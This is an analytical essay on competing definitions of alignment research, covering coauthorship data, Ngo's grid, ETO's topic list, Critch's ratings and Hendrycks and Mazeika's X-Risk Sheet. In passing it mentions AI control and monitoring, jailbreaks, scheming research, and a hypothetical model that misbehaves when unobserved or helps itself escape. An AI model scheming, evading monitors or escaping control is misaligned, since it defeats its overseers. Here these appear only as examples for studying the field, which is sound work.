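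In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) treated safety and ethics as two tracks of alignment research and measured how often people on one track write papers with people on the other. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labeled a paper pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, and pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. The remaining 9.5% were mixed. They then classified authors by their papers and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

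They report that 83.1% of collaborations in this network joined two people from the same group. If two groups of roughly equal size chose co-authors at random, the share would be about half. The reported share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the groups counts against each group's percentage but only once in the total. For every such collaboration, the two lower percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics, which makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%. The numbers fit exactly if the calculation contains no mixed authors, yet 51% of authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned them to one side. If they left them out, their measure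 of the gap excludes most of the people who might bridge it.

They also describe the connection between the groups as fragile, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains from safety to ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration probably arises because a few people in machine learning have very many co-authors. Better evidence of a real separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

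This study labels people by what they write about, not by which community they feel part of. Specialists in computer vision and speech recognition presumably also prefer to work with others in their own field, but Roytburg and Miller don't compare their results with any such pair of fields. Their results do suggest that researchers usually work with people who write about the same topic, so definitions by affiliation and by subject matter would agree about many papers. They would disagree about a study of racial bias by an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller count such a study as alignment research, while a definition based on membership of the alignment community would exclude it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose this kind of exclusion.

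### Ngo's objections

Ngo feared that the definition by intent would turn into one by affiliation. He imagined reading a paper by someone he had never heard of and not knowing whether it was alignment research until he had looked the author up on Facebook to see how close they were to the AI safety community.

This problem is even plainer with a definition by affiliation, since two papers with identical text could differ in whether they count as alignment research. If the purpose is to classify papers, I see no good answer to the objection.

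 It has less force when people are choosing a colleague or a mentor, because then they have good reason to look beyond the papers.

Defining the field by motive doesn't have to lead to defining it by personal connections, since an outsider can state a motive as well as an insider can. But when a paper includes no statement of motive, or the judge suspects that the statement is there for show, the judge may rely on the researcher's reputation instead.

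The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* has a policy of not excluding papers merely for failing to mention transformative AI, because its compilers wanted to support researchers at institutions where mentioning it would seem weird. They used "motivated" to mean that a topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results, not that the motive was altruistic. Jacob still thought that a focus on motivation could favor certain organizations, because people judge motivation by an organization's brand, and one of the compilers agreed.

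Jacob then imagined a group at MIRI working on the same kind of proofs as the Kolter group but with little academic success. He suspected that their papers would be included. The compiler thought this possible, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to safety in the paper, which would either reveal a real connection or trick a non-expert into seeing one. The case shows that people can end up judging by affiliation while trying to avoid it. It doesn't show that an expert grantmaker would make the same mistake, because the compilers were short of time and technical expertise.

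Ngo also feared that selecting people by their beliefs would reward the in-group and create factions. Grants, workshop places, career coaching and mentoring would go to people who "express the right shibboleths". The reader who proposed the definition by intent agreed that shibboleths shouldn't decide grants and said that grantmakers should ask whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment. This is a good answer for grants, but it sets aside the definition by intent. It helps less with workshops and mentoring, because organizers often choose people before seeing a proposal.

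The in-group controls a lot of money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The greater danger may be that mistakes go uncorrected, because colleagues who share standards of criticism can also share blind spots. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the research on ape language that went wrong some fifty years ago. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that people worried about rogue AI may be too ready to see it.

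The evidence for factions is weaker. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track how one community discussed AI risks. After the release of ChatGPT, the discussion moved towards more tangible risks, but most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, and the community did not split into ideological camps. This counts against the idea that a community with strong shared beliefs must split into factions. However, a study of participants misses people who stayed away because they felt unwelcome, and the divide between safety and ethics may be partly a divide between participants and those people.

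Ngo argued from history that breakthroughs have often come from people whom establishment scientists disliked, so people should judge the research itself. Alignment researchers were once such outsiders. Saphra told Transformer that academics viewed them with suspicion, as if they were recruiting for a religion. Having their own institutions let them develop ideas that most university departments would have turned away, which is a reason to favor a close community. But the community now has its own funders, forums and training programs, and it is the establishment to a newcomer who disagrees with it. Many people whom establishments disliked were also wrong. The history is a reason to give outsiders a way in, such as the promotion of posts from LessWrong, but not to prefer them.

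The main reply to Ngo is that shared concern steers people towards better problems, and he partly accepted it. But this supports a definition by affiliation only if members roughly agree on which problems are better, and the discussion under Ngo's post suggests that they don't. Ngo credited Chris Olah with doing more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Another commenter called Olah's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment" and attributed this to Olah's motivation. When asked whether he was inferring the work's irrelevance from Olah's motives, the commenter said no. He said he had a detailed view of the alignment problem, on which Olah's work was about as relevant as that of the top capabilities researchers.

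The same commenter listed people whose work he did consider relevant, including Christiano, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the team at Redwood. A third participant had guessed that he would favor agent foundations above all, and later admitted the guess was wrong. This is one conversation, but the people in it knew the field well and still disagreed about what was relevant to it. Membership may show that someone has thought seriously about how AI could go wrong, but not which research they think would help, and they may be mistaken about that too.

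## Defining the field by subject matter and method

A definition by subject matter classifies a paper by its topic or method, regardless of the author's motives. The commenter who called Chris Olah's work nearly irrelevant to alignment made the same distinction when he said that he was judging the research and not Olah's motives. Under this definition, two papers with identical text always get the same answer, and nobody has to investigate an unknown author. It is harder to decide which topics or methods count. A definition can list them or describe the kind of research that alignment needs.

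### A list of topics

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a website that tracks trends in AI research, including safety research. There is no authoritative journal or standard category for identifying safety papers, so ETO wrote its own definition with analysts at CSET, a Georgetown center that studies technology and security. The definition of AI safety research includes alignment as one of several topics.

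ETO counts research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" in real-world conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects". It does so because a system that does well in the laboratory can do badly in use if real data differ from its training data or somebody feeds it malicious inputs.

The words "focused on" mean that a paper's main subject has to qualify, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The subject also has to bear directly on the safe use of AI systems. A paper arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to an ethics of duty probably wouldn't count, but a paper on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably would. A paper on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network during training, probably wouldn't count, although more accurate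 systems may also be more robust.

The "intended functions" are the ones a system's creators or deployers have in mind, so the definition doesn't depend on the researcher's own motives. If the creators haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes that they don't want what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, it assumes that people who design driverless cars don't intend them to kill anyone.

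The list includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values and intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It also includes the specification of goals, the testing of systems in the settings where people use them, and research on AI systems that work well with people or other non-AI agents. It excludes arguments about what fairness or ethics requires, most work on protecting privacy in machine learning, surveys of researchers, research agendas, and the use of AI to solve safety problems that exist independently of AI, such as network intrusions. ETO treats some other articles as less likely to qualify, including those that base their case on benchmark scores, those whose main contribution is to reframe a problem, and those about public policy. It leaves out papers whose relevance is unclear.

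CSET's staff used the definition to label a set of articles, and ETO revised the definition over several rounds. ETO then wrote labeling functions, simple rules for predicting whether an article is about safety from clues such as keywords or the year of publication. It tested these rules on one part of the data and kept those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule identified as safety research were correctly identified. ETO used these rules to roughly label a training set, trained a classifier on those labels, checked it on a further set of articles and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

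The 74% threshold applies to individual rules, not to the classifier as a whole, whose accuracy may be higher because one rule can make up for another's mistakes. The threshold also reflects only wrong inclusions, so a rule could reach high precision by recognizing a few obvious papers and missing all the rest. The classifier also uses the year of publication, which may be a useful clue but has nothing to do with a paper's subject, so its definition differs slightly from the one the staff applied.

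ETO made its definition broad to include many plausible ideas of AI safety, and it warns that someone with a narrower concern may have a different body of research in mind. It asks readers to treat its counts as estimates.

The definition is broad enough to include work that has little to do with safety. A paper on helping a speech recognizer cope with traffic noise would qualify, since the list includes noise in a system's inputs. A paper on helping a warehouse robot work alongside people might qualify too, even if its main effect was to make the robot more capable. The problem starts in the first half of the definition, because nearly every product team wants its system to perform its intended function in real-world conditions.

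The list is also surprisingly narrow in excluding research agendas, which rules out MIRI's 2014 agenda. Agent foundations work would often fail to qualify too, since much of it reframes problems. Excluding agendas makes sense for an organization that wants to count findings, but it makes less sense in a definition of alignment research.

### Dividing research by method

Alignment researchers were sorting their own work by method before Ngo proposed a definition. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) distinguished work that tries to clarify confusing ideas, such as deception or power-seeking, from work that tests those ideas in experiments or adapts existing fields of AI to alignment. adamShimi argued that alignment needs both, and did not intend the distinction to separate real alignment research from fake. On this view, researchers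 without the conceptual work would be good at building and understanding models but wouldn't know what to watch out for. They would understand the problem if they had only the conceptual work, but would be unable to act on it in time.

The division was hard to apply even to the work of people in the conversation. Rob Bensinger asked where MIRI's software experiments on new foundations for AI belonged, since they were far from ordinary machine learning but still involved running code. adamShimi answered that the experiments were applied and the rest of the work conceptual, because the division was meant to classify pieces of research, not researchers. Bensinger thought he might prefer a two-dimensional grid, with one axis running from existing kinds of AI to new ones and the other from whiteboards to code.

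Ngo's grid came three years later and uses different dimensions. It has the more ambitious purpose of ranking kinds of research by how much they belong to alignment.

### Ngo's two criteria

Ngo doubts that people can classify research by its effects case by case, so in *Defining alignment research* he argues that two general traits make research valuable for preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AGI.

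One distinguishing feature of alignment research is its focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehavior that may be very rare and may happen mostly when the model's inputs suggest that nobody will notice. A model that behaves well in all but one of a million conversations has an excellent average, but that average is not reassuring if the model helps itself escape in the remaining one.

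Ngo compares this with computer security. Ideally, all software engineers would build security into their designs, and most software engineering would count as security work. In practice, making a system highly secure takes different skills, and it seldom happens unless a team makes it a main priority. He expects the same of AI, because developers face heavy pressure to sacrifice some worst-case performance for better average performance.

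He doesn't claim that research on the worst case is going well. Misbehavior is hard to study when it is rare. Researchers can search for examples by red-teaming, which means attacking a model to make it fail, but they will find only the failures they can provoke. Proving mathematically that a model has an important safety property would be more principled, but even stating most such properties precisely would take major breakthroughs. No one knows how well methods that work on today's models will work on more capable ones.

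The other trait is a scientific approach. Ngo writes that engineers mainly want to make things work, while scientists mainly want to understand how they work, and that nobody understands neural networks well enough to say much about how an AGI would behave. He also expects scientific breakthroughs to be fairly simple and easy to recognize, like a physical theory that makes precise predictions. He contrasts them with complicated software, which needs checking line by line. He is therefore hopeful that AI could do some of the science in a way people can verify.

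But "scientific" is too broad, because much of the science of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, will mainly help people design better optimizers. So Ngo narrows the criterion to research on cognition rather than behavior, and borrows the terms "cognitivist" and "behaviorist" from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviorists held that scientists could study the behavior of people and animals but not their mental states. B. F. Skinner explained language as a set of responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky objected that this could not explain how people deal with endless new sentences. Jane Goodall and Frans de Waal found animals doing things too sophisticated to fit the idea that they simply learn from reward.

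Ngo thinks machine learning is now about where psychology was in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data determine behavior and assume by default that a model is a bundle of rules of thumb. That is reasonable for a model with one narrow task, but when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, its behavior is hard to predict without some account of its internal workings. Ngo sees the central difficulty of alignment as the fact that outward behavior doesn't reveal a system's motives.

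The history supports Ngo less neatly than he suggests. Goodall and de Waal watched animals without looking inside their brains. Their success is evidence for observing patiently and being willing to explain behavior by what an animal thinks and wants, and a researcher could do both by talking to a language model at length. Ngo himself traces reinforcement learning back to Skinner, so behaviorism did produce useful ideas, and he says that psychology eventually combined the study of behavior with the study of cognition. That precedent suggests that the best alignment research might do the same.

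### The grid

*Defining alignment research* combines the two criteria into a grid of nine kinds of research, with a "pessimistic case" between the average and worst cases.

| | Average performance | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behavior (behaviorist)** | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
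| **Science of cognition (cognitivist)** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. AI control is the attempt to keep an AI from doing serious damage even if it is trying to, for instance by having another model monitor it.

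Ngo defines capabilities research as research near the top left of the grid and alignment research as research near the bottom right. Other research falls on a spectrum between them, and he would like more researchers to move towards the alignment end. Whether a paper "is alignment" is then a matter of degree, which suits work that serves both purposes. AI control is also close to alignment on this spectrum, although it would not meet Christiano's 2018 definition for the same reason that a secure box does not.

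However, Ngo doesn't say how to turn the two-dimensional grid into a one-dimensional spectrum. The simplest way is to count steps from the top left, moving only down or to the right. Scaling is then at 0 and agent foundations at 4, while adversarial robustness, scalable oversight and concept-based interpretability are all at 2. If a step down counts double, on the view that understanding cognition matters more than attending to the worst case, those three move to 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Ngo's closing sentence also leaves the matter open, since he says that by promoting alignment he means advancing research that is worst-case "and/or" cognitivist. A clever patch against hostile inputs is alignment research if he means "or", but meets only one of the two criteria if he means "and".

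The grid also has no proper place for most machine-learning research. Ngo calls this applications research, meaning work that improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalize, and he counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. But a project to improve a model's ability to sort fruit is engineering aimed at average performance, so the two criteria put it in the same cell as scaling. Excluding such work requires judging how general its results are before using the grid.

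Ngo's placement of adversarial robustness in the engineering row is odd for a different reason. He acknowledges that researchers have done a lot of rigorous science on hostile inputs, but he classes the subject as engineering because the best defenses seem to him fairly hacky and unprincipled. A careful theoretical study of why networks are vulnerable isn't engineering just because other people's defenses are crude. The grid shows where Ngo thinks the typical work in a subfield belongs, and a particular paper may belong in another cell.

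Ngo acknowledges that placement is subjective and expects it to change. Hostile inputs used to be pictures that an image model misclassified. Now they include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its developers' instructions. He thinks the central examples will eventually be inputs that make a model actively try to cause harm. He hopes the work near the alignment corner will one day merge into a rigorous science of artificial values.

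*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the 2026 paper that uses the sentences about Mary and John, shows how much judgement it takes to place a single paper. It looks for signs of failure in a model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it runs, so it belongs in the cognitivist row. The column is less obvious. The paper goes beyond average performance by studying failure, but a model that supplies the wrong name is making an ordinary mistake, not misbehaving because it predicts that it won't be caught. The pessimistic case therefore seems the best fit. Someone who expected the same method to expose deception might move the paper one column to the right, but that placement would depend on a prediction about the method's uses.

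### Proposed changes to the axes

A later review posted under *Defining alignment research* agrees with the direction of both criteria but rewrites them. The reviewer would replace the distinction between cognition and behavior with one between research that explains underlying mechanisms and research that only records surface patterns. Looking inside a model would not be enough, because a paper can deal entirely with an algorithm's internals and report only that changing a certain setting improves performance. The 2026 paper's finding would also be a surface pattern, despite being about the model's internals, if certain activations merely tend to accompany failure and nobody can say why the model fails.

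The reviewer would also replace the distinction between worst and average cases with one between robust and fragile methods. It isn't clear which situations to average over, and a rare failure may have a systematic cause rather than be bad luck. A fragile method works if people can tolerate failures, because they can amend the system after each one until they are satisfied. They need a robust method if they can't tolerate even one failure.

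Two further axes would be new to the grid. The first is whether research is precise or vague. The reviewer prefers precise, ideally mathematical, statements, but admits that precision may just be part of robustness. Precision isn't sufficient by itself. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size, are precise but don't explain the mechanism behind the improvement. The second axis is whether research deals with the AI alone or also with the people it is supposed to serve. People are confused about their own preferences and about what it would mean to solve a problem without undesirable side effects, so the reviewer wants a theory of agents that applies to both humans and AIs. Ngo also hopes for an eventual science that covers biological minds, though the grid doesn't reflect this.

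The reviewer gives a clearer reason than Ngo does for thinking that these traits distinguish alignment research. Deep, robust and precise work also helps capabilities, but shallow and fragile work is often enough to advance them, because developers can try something, see it fail and try again. The reviewer thinks shallow and fragile work is unlikely to be enough for alignment.

This argument depends on whether people will get second chances. If AI systems fail in small ways first and developers can correct them, fragile methods such as RLHF, with frequent repairs, might help alignment a good deal. They won't if nobody can recover from the first serious failure. The axes describe methods, but the case for using them to rank research depends on a view of how the danger will arise.

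Another commenter suggested adding that alignment research focuses on problems that future systems will have. The commenter thought this would help distinguish it from the large amount of academic work on the safety of current models, though current problems can sometimes stand in for later ones.

Neither the grid nor the review's new axes measure feasibility. Agent foundations is in the corner that defines alignment research, but moving there helps only if the work can produce something usable in time. Ngo agreed with the reader who saw little value in leaving scalable oversight for agent foundations, and said that a research direction's position on the spectrum should take its feasibility into account. Bensinger wrote in his replies to adamShimi that MIRI had itself diversified away from its traditional focus, mainly because it had come to think there might not be time to finish the core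 work on agent foundations. Taking feasibility into account could therefore move agent foundations, which defines one end of the spectrum, and it would make a paper's classification depend on forecasts about AI.

The two definitions by subject matter disagree most about abstract work. ETO's rules make it hard for such work to qualify, while Ngo's grid has it as the clearest case of alignment research. Conversely, a study of bias in a credit-scoring system is a standard example of safety research for ETO but would usually count as applications research on Ngo's grid. They differ partly because ETO was defining safety and Ngo was defining alignment. But the disagreement also shows that defining the field by subject matter instead of by author doesn't make the definition neutral, because whoever writes the list or draws the axes must first decide which problem the research is supposed to solve.

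### Ngo's later doubts about the concept

Ngo has since written that he often refers back to his 2024 post and still considers it underrated. But his more recent writing focuses less on sorting research into categories and more on the concepts researchers think with.

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) writes that alignment researchers used to find it hard to talk to other machine-learning researchers because the two groups had different ontologies, or basic sets of concepts. Alignment researchers discussed, for example, "situational awareness", roughly an AI's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Many machine-learning researchers saw little sense in even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain language, since one was supposed to specify its goals through a reward function. Large language models then turned out to be easier to describe in the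 alignment researchers' terms. Ngo thinks that the mainstream adopted some of these terms without working out how they fit with its other ideas, and that most researchers would still give a confused answer if asked why a model follows instructions.

Ngo now regards his own efforts to translate alignment into the language of machine learning as much less valuable than he once did. His main example of what can go wrong is weak-to-strong generalization, which Ilya Sutskever and others pursued at OpenAI. He considered it unpromising from the start because it stayed within the mainstream's concepts. A list of topics couldn't capture this objection, because the research was openly about alignment and Ngo thought it framed the problem in the wrong terms.

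In 2026, Ngo put "alignment research" on a list of concepts he considers too vague or confused to support clear thinking about AGI, along with "scheming", "AGI timelines" and "P(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe). He had also called the concept confused in 2024, but that time he offered a replacement. He now mostly points to people who he thinks are developing better concepts, including MIRI's former agent foundations team and several writers who try to understand language models through the personas they adopt.

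He adds that the notion of a persona fits neither the mainstream's ontology nor that of alignment researchers. This is a problem for a definition by subject matter, because a keyword rule will tend to miss a new line of work until its vocabulary becomes familiar, and a list of topics will omit it until someone revises the list. Ngo's grid works better for new work, since one can always ask whether the work deals with cognition and the worst case.

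Ngo's account relies heavily on dividing the safety community into two groups. One is closer to effective altruism and has most of the money and jobs, and the other is closer to the forum LessWrong. He argues that nearly everyone with important new ideas is detached from the first group. One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* worried that this would polarize people along group lines. That worry is reasonable, given that Ngo objected in 2024 to judging research by its authors' standing with the in-group. His claim is only about who has produced good concepts, but hurried readers could easily use it to decide whose work deserves to be read.

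The same commenter argued that researchers don't need to settle what "alignment" means before they work with a concept such as scheming or run experiments on honesty. Another participant, leogao, had yet to see anything valuable come out of the work on personas, which looked to him like stories that no evidence could refute. He was cynical about the typical safety work at AI companies but had come to think that even this did more good than the persona work. He argued that if AI systems soon start to build their successors, the alignment of current models will matter directly.

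## Defining the field by what the work contributes to safety

When leogao preferred ordinary safety work at AI companies to the work on personas, he was comparing how much good each did. A definition by contribution makes this the test for belonging to the field. The argument for it is that the field exists to make AI safe, and a safety method works equally well whoever invented it. Research should therefore get credit for what it does for safety, and a researcher's motives and community ties should count only as evidence of that.

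It follows that useful work belongs to the field even when outsiders do it. For example, a well-known paper by Aleksander Madry and others presents a way of training neural networks to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that this technique could one day reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. They reason that a powerful AI might look for flaws in the objective people have given it, much as an attacker looks for flaws in an image classifier. Their argument would hold even if Madry's team had never thought about extinction. A theorem that contributes nothing to safety falls outside the field, even if a member of the Alignment Forum spent a year on it and sincerely hoped it would help.

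This argument is about safety, but the definition is supposed to be of alignment research. If every contribution to safety counts, then a secure box for an AI, an international treaty and a better lock on a data center door all count as alignment research. A narrower definition would count only work that improves the alignment of AI systems. *Defining alignment research* includes a version like this, which Ngo calls tempting but rejects. Under that version, work is alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AIs more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to make AIs more capable. This is closer to what the words mean, but the argument for it is weaker, because people who only want AI to be safe have no reason to prefer a better-behaved model to an equally effective box.

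### Actual and expected effects

"Contribution" can mean the effect on safety that a piece of work actually has, or the effect people could expect when they chose to do it. It can also mean the work's effect on safety compared with its effect on capabilities, whether actual or expected.

Judging work by its actual effect on safety is the most literal approach, and it might suit a historian or a prize committee. But nobody knows the effect when the work begins, and it can change long after the work ends. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, credits a rarely cited 2002 paper on "value alignment" with introducing the concept of alignment into AI research. As far as he knows, its authors weren't motivated by existential safety, and the later alignment literature that is motivated by it doesn't cite them. So the paper has probably contributed little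 to safety. If somebody now found a use for it in safety work, this definition would make it alignment research more than twenty years after publication.

A definition based on actual effects would also exclude some honest failures, which the definition by intent includes. Some failures do contribute, since research can help a field by identifying dead ends, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. But others teach nobody anything, for instance when a software bug ruins the experiment.

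The expected effect is a better basis. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of producing a reliable test for deception, then at the time of the funding decision it is worth about a tenth as much as the test, even if it later fails. The reviewer who proposed new axes for Ngo's grid took this view, asking which properties make research beneficial "in expectation" for reducing risk from AI.

The drawback is that a paper's status depends on a forecast that somebody has to make. If the researchers make it themselves, the definition will mostly agree with the definition by intent, because people who want to make AI safer usually expect their own projects to help. If respected members of the community make it, affiliation may influence the result. Ngo's grid is meant to avoid case-by-case forecasts by using general traits of research instead. The most defensible standard is probably what a well-informed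 person would have predicted from the evidence available at the time, but well-informed people often disagree, and it isn't obvious that any of them can forecast a paper's contribution well.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, especially where people can use experiments or formal methods. These methods should make it easier to tell whether a result is correct. But a correct result can still be useless for safety, so judging what the work contributes still requires a forecast.

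### Safety relative to capabilities

Much research that helps safety also makes AI more capable. Scalable oversight, for example, can catch a model's misbehavior, but Ngo expects it to become important for producing training data too, once AI outputs are too hard for unaided people to label correctly. Counting only the benefit to safety would give such work too much credit. Christiano dealt with this in a call for funding applications by asking for work that advances alignment more than AI in general.

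The comparison is easier to follow in terms of dates. Suppose that adequate safety methods will be ready on date *A* and that dangerous systems will arrive on date *D*. The lead time for safety is *D* − *A*, which is negative if the methods come too late. A project brings the safety methods forward by *S* months and the dangerous systems forward by *C* months, so the new lead time is (*D* − *C*) − (*A* − *S*). Subtracting the old lead time leaves the project's effect:

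**change in lead time = *S* − *C***

A hypothetical project that brings safety methods forward by two months and dangerous systems forward by one adds a month to the lead time, so it counts as a contribution. A second forecaster might agree about the safety methods but expect the project to bring dangerous systems forward by three months. By that estimate, the project shortens the lead time by a month and does harm. The project's experiments, authors and motives are the same under both forecasts.

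The estimates can also include uncertainty. Suppose the same project has a one-in-ten chance of bringing safety methods forward by twenty months and otherwise does nothing for safety. It brings dangerous systems forward by one month either way. Its expected benefit to safety is still two months, so its expected effect on the lead time is still plus one month, but there is a nine-in-ten chance that it shortens the lead time by a month. On these numbers, the project would be harmful even in expectation if its chance of success were below one in twenty.

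The formula is a rough model. It gives every month the same value, although a month could matter enormously if safety methods were going to arrive slightly late and hardly at all if they were going to arrive decades early. It also counts faster progress in capabilities only as a harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika think greater capability has mixed effects, because more intelligent models can avoid some failures but can also act more destructively. They call the unintended capability gains from safety research "capabilities externalities" and want researchers to measure them.

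Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method advances a particular safety goal, and then check whether it also improves scores that tend to go with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags unusual inputs. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a team could raise its safety score by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't regard that as making the model safer than it would have been by default, but they do credit methods that improve anomaly detection without raising accuracy much.

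This replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, which is an advantage, but the measurement covers only what the method does to a model now. It doesn't show whether somebody will later build a more capable system on the same idea, and an ImageNet score can't be converted into months.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a project can improve the ratio while worsening the difference. Suppose a field's work brings safety methods forward by one month and dangerous systems forward by four. Adding a project with *S* = 1 and *C* = 2 brings the totals to two and six months. The ratio rises from a quarter to a third, but the project shortens the lead time by a month. Their more cautious advice, that safety research should try to avoid advancing general capabilities at all, doesn't have this problem.

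Critch and Christiano disagreed about research on keeping AI systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Their disagreement shows how a single assumption can decide whether research seems to help. Critch thought reliability dominated deployment decisions so much that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, better methods mostly bring the release date forward and do little to make the released system more reliable.

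Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to ten. Without the new methods, it would have released a system that scored five on each. If the methods raise reliability to seven, the company can release a system that scores three on speed, and the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

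In the formula, *S* is close to zero on Critch's assumption, so even a small *C* makes the result negative. On Christiano's assumption, *S* is larger and the result could be positive. But Critch didn't judge the research to be negative overall. He gave it one out of ten for helpfulness and added that he wasn't asking anyone to fear it for bringing powerful AI closer.

### Critch's ratings

That score comes from a table in which Critch, then a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, rated ten research areas. He had formed his views mainly while working for two years with David Krueger on a longer report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which discusses how 29 research directions might lower or raise existential risk.

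Critch's main rating was for how much contributions to an area would help existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He didn't assume that only safety projects would use the results, so an area could score badly because other people were likely to use them harmfully. He separately rated how much a researcher concerned about existential safety would learn from the area, and how neglected it was, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. The ratings for helpfulness and educational value were as follows.

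| Area | What researchers work on | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Educational value (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for the effects of AI | 8 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Human–robot interaction | Designing how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
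| Fairness | Making the decisions of AI systems fair | 6 | 5 |
| Side-effect minimization | Preventing unintended effects when an AI pursues a goal | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Understanding agency and decision-making mathematically | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 6 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable when conditions change | 1 | 4 |
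| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide an AI | 1 | 4 |

These scores do not track whether an area belongs to alignment or whether its researchers aim to improve safety. Critch notes that most research on fairness and computational social choice was not done with existential safety in mind, yet he scores both well above agent foundations. Preference learning, which is central to alignment in the narrow sense, shares the lowest score because he expects companies to use it mostly to sell products and advertising. He also criticizes alignment research in general, arguing that progress in it lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use.

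Critch favors fairness, interpretability and social choice largely because of their political effects. Governments rarely require companies to do something that seems technically impossible. A company can easily argue that a requirement is unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years of research away, but less easily if the method is a year away or already exists. Computer scientists can therefore make regulation easier by solving the relevant technical problem in advance. Such work contributes to safety through a future law, so forecasting its contribution means predicting politics as well as technology.

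Christiano objected that Critch had underrated alignment. He argued that AI systems might pursue things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Developers who could better control what their systems were trying to do would be less likely to produce such systems. Critch answered that giving everyone a more obedient AI wouldn't necessarily make society better able to survive, and might speed up destructive competition. He thought the largest share of the danger came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Christiano suspected that most of the unusual views in Critch's post came from unusual estimates of how large various risks are. If so, two people could agree about everything a paper achieves and still disagree about whether it contributes to safety.

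Critch didn't intend his scores as a definition of alignment research. He reserved "alignment" for getting an AI to do what a person or institution wants, and argued that people shouldn't use it as a synonym for existential safety. Combining his scores with the broad definition by contribution would imply that most work on alignment is barely alignment research, while a study of voting algorithms is a good example of it. That is a reason to use the broad definition for "AI safety research" instead.

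The scores also apply to whole areas, and papers within an area can differ a great deal. Critch wrote that targeted contributions to agent foundations could be extremely helpful, but that arbitrary ones were not necessarily helpful. He called all the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had hardly deferred to other researchers. They are openly one person's forecasts, and they don't come with a method that would lead anyone else to the same numbers.

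### A questionnaire for individual papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer something closer to a method, an "X-Risk Sheet" of fifteen questions for researchers to answer about a paper. Eight concern the paper's long-term effects, including the dangers it might reduce, whether its results are fragile, and whether competition would discourage companies from using it. Six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and one of these requires researchers to name a way the work could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Researchers can use the last question to add anything else.

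The sheet does not require a direct link between a paper and a particular disaster. Drawing on safety engineering, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, so research can help by making safety features cheaper or by improving a field's attitude to safety. This approach seems fair to useful work with indirect effects, but also makes it easier to find a contribution in almost any paper. They add that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant to existential risk.

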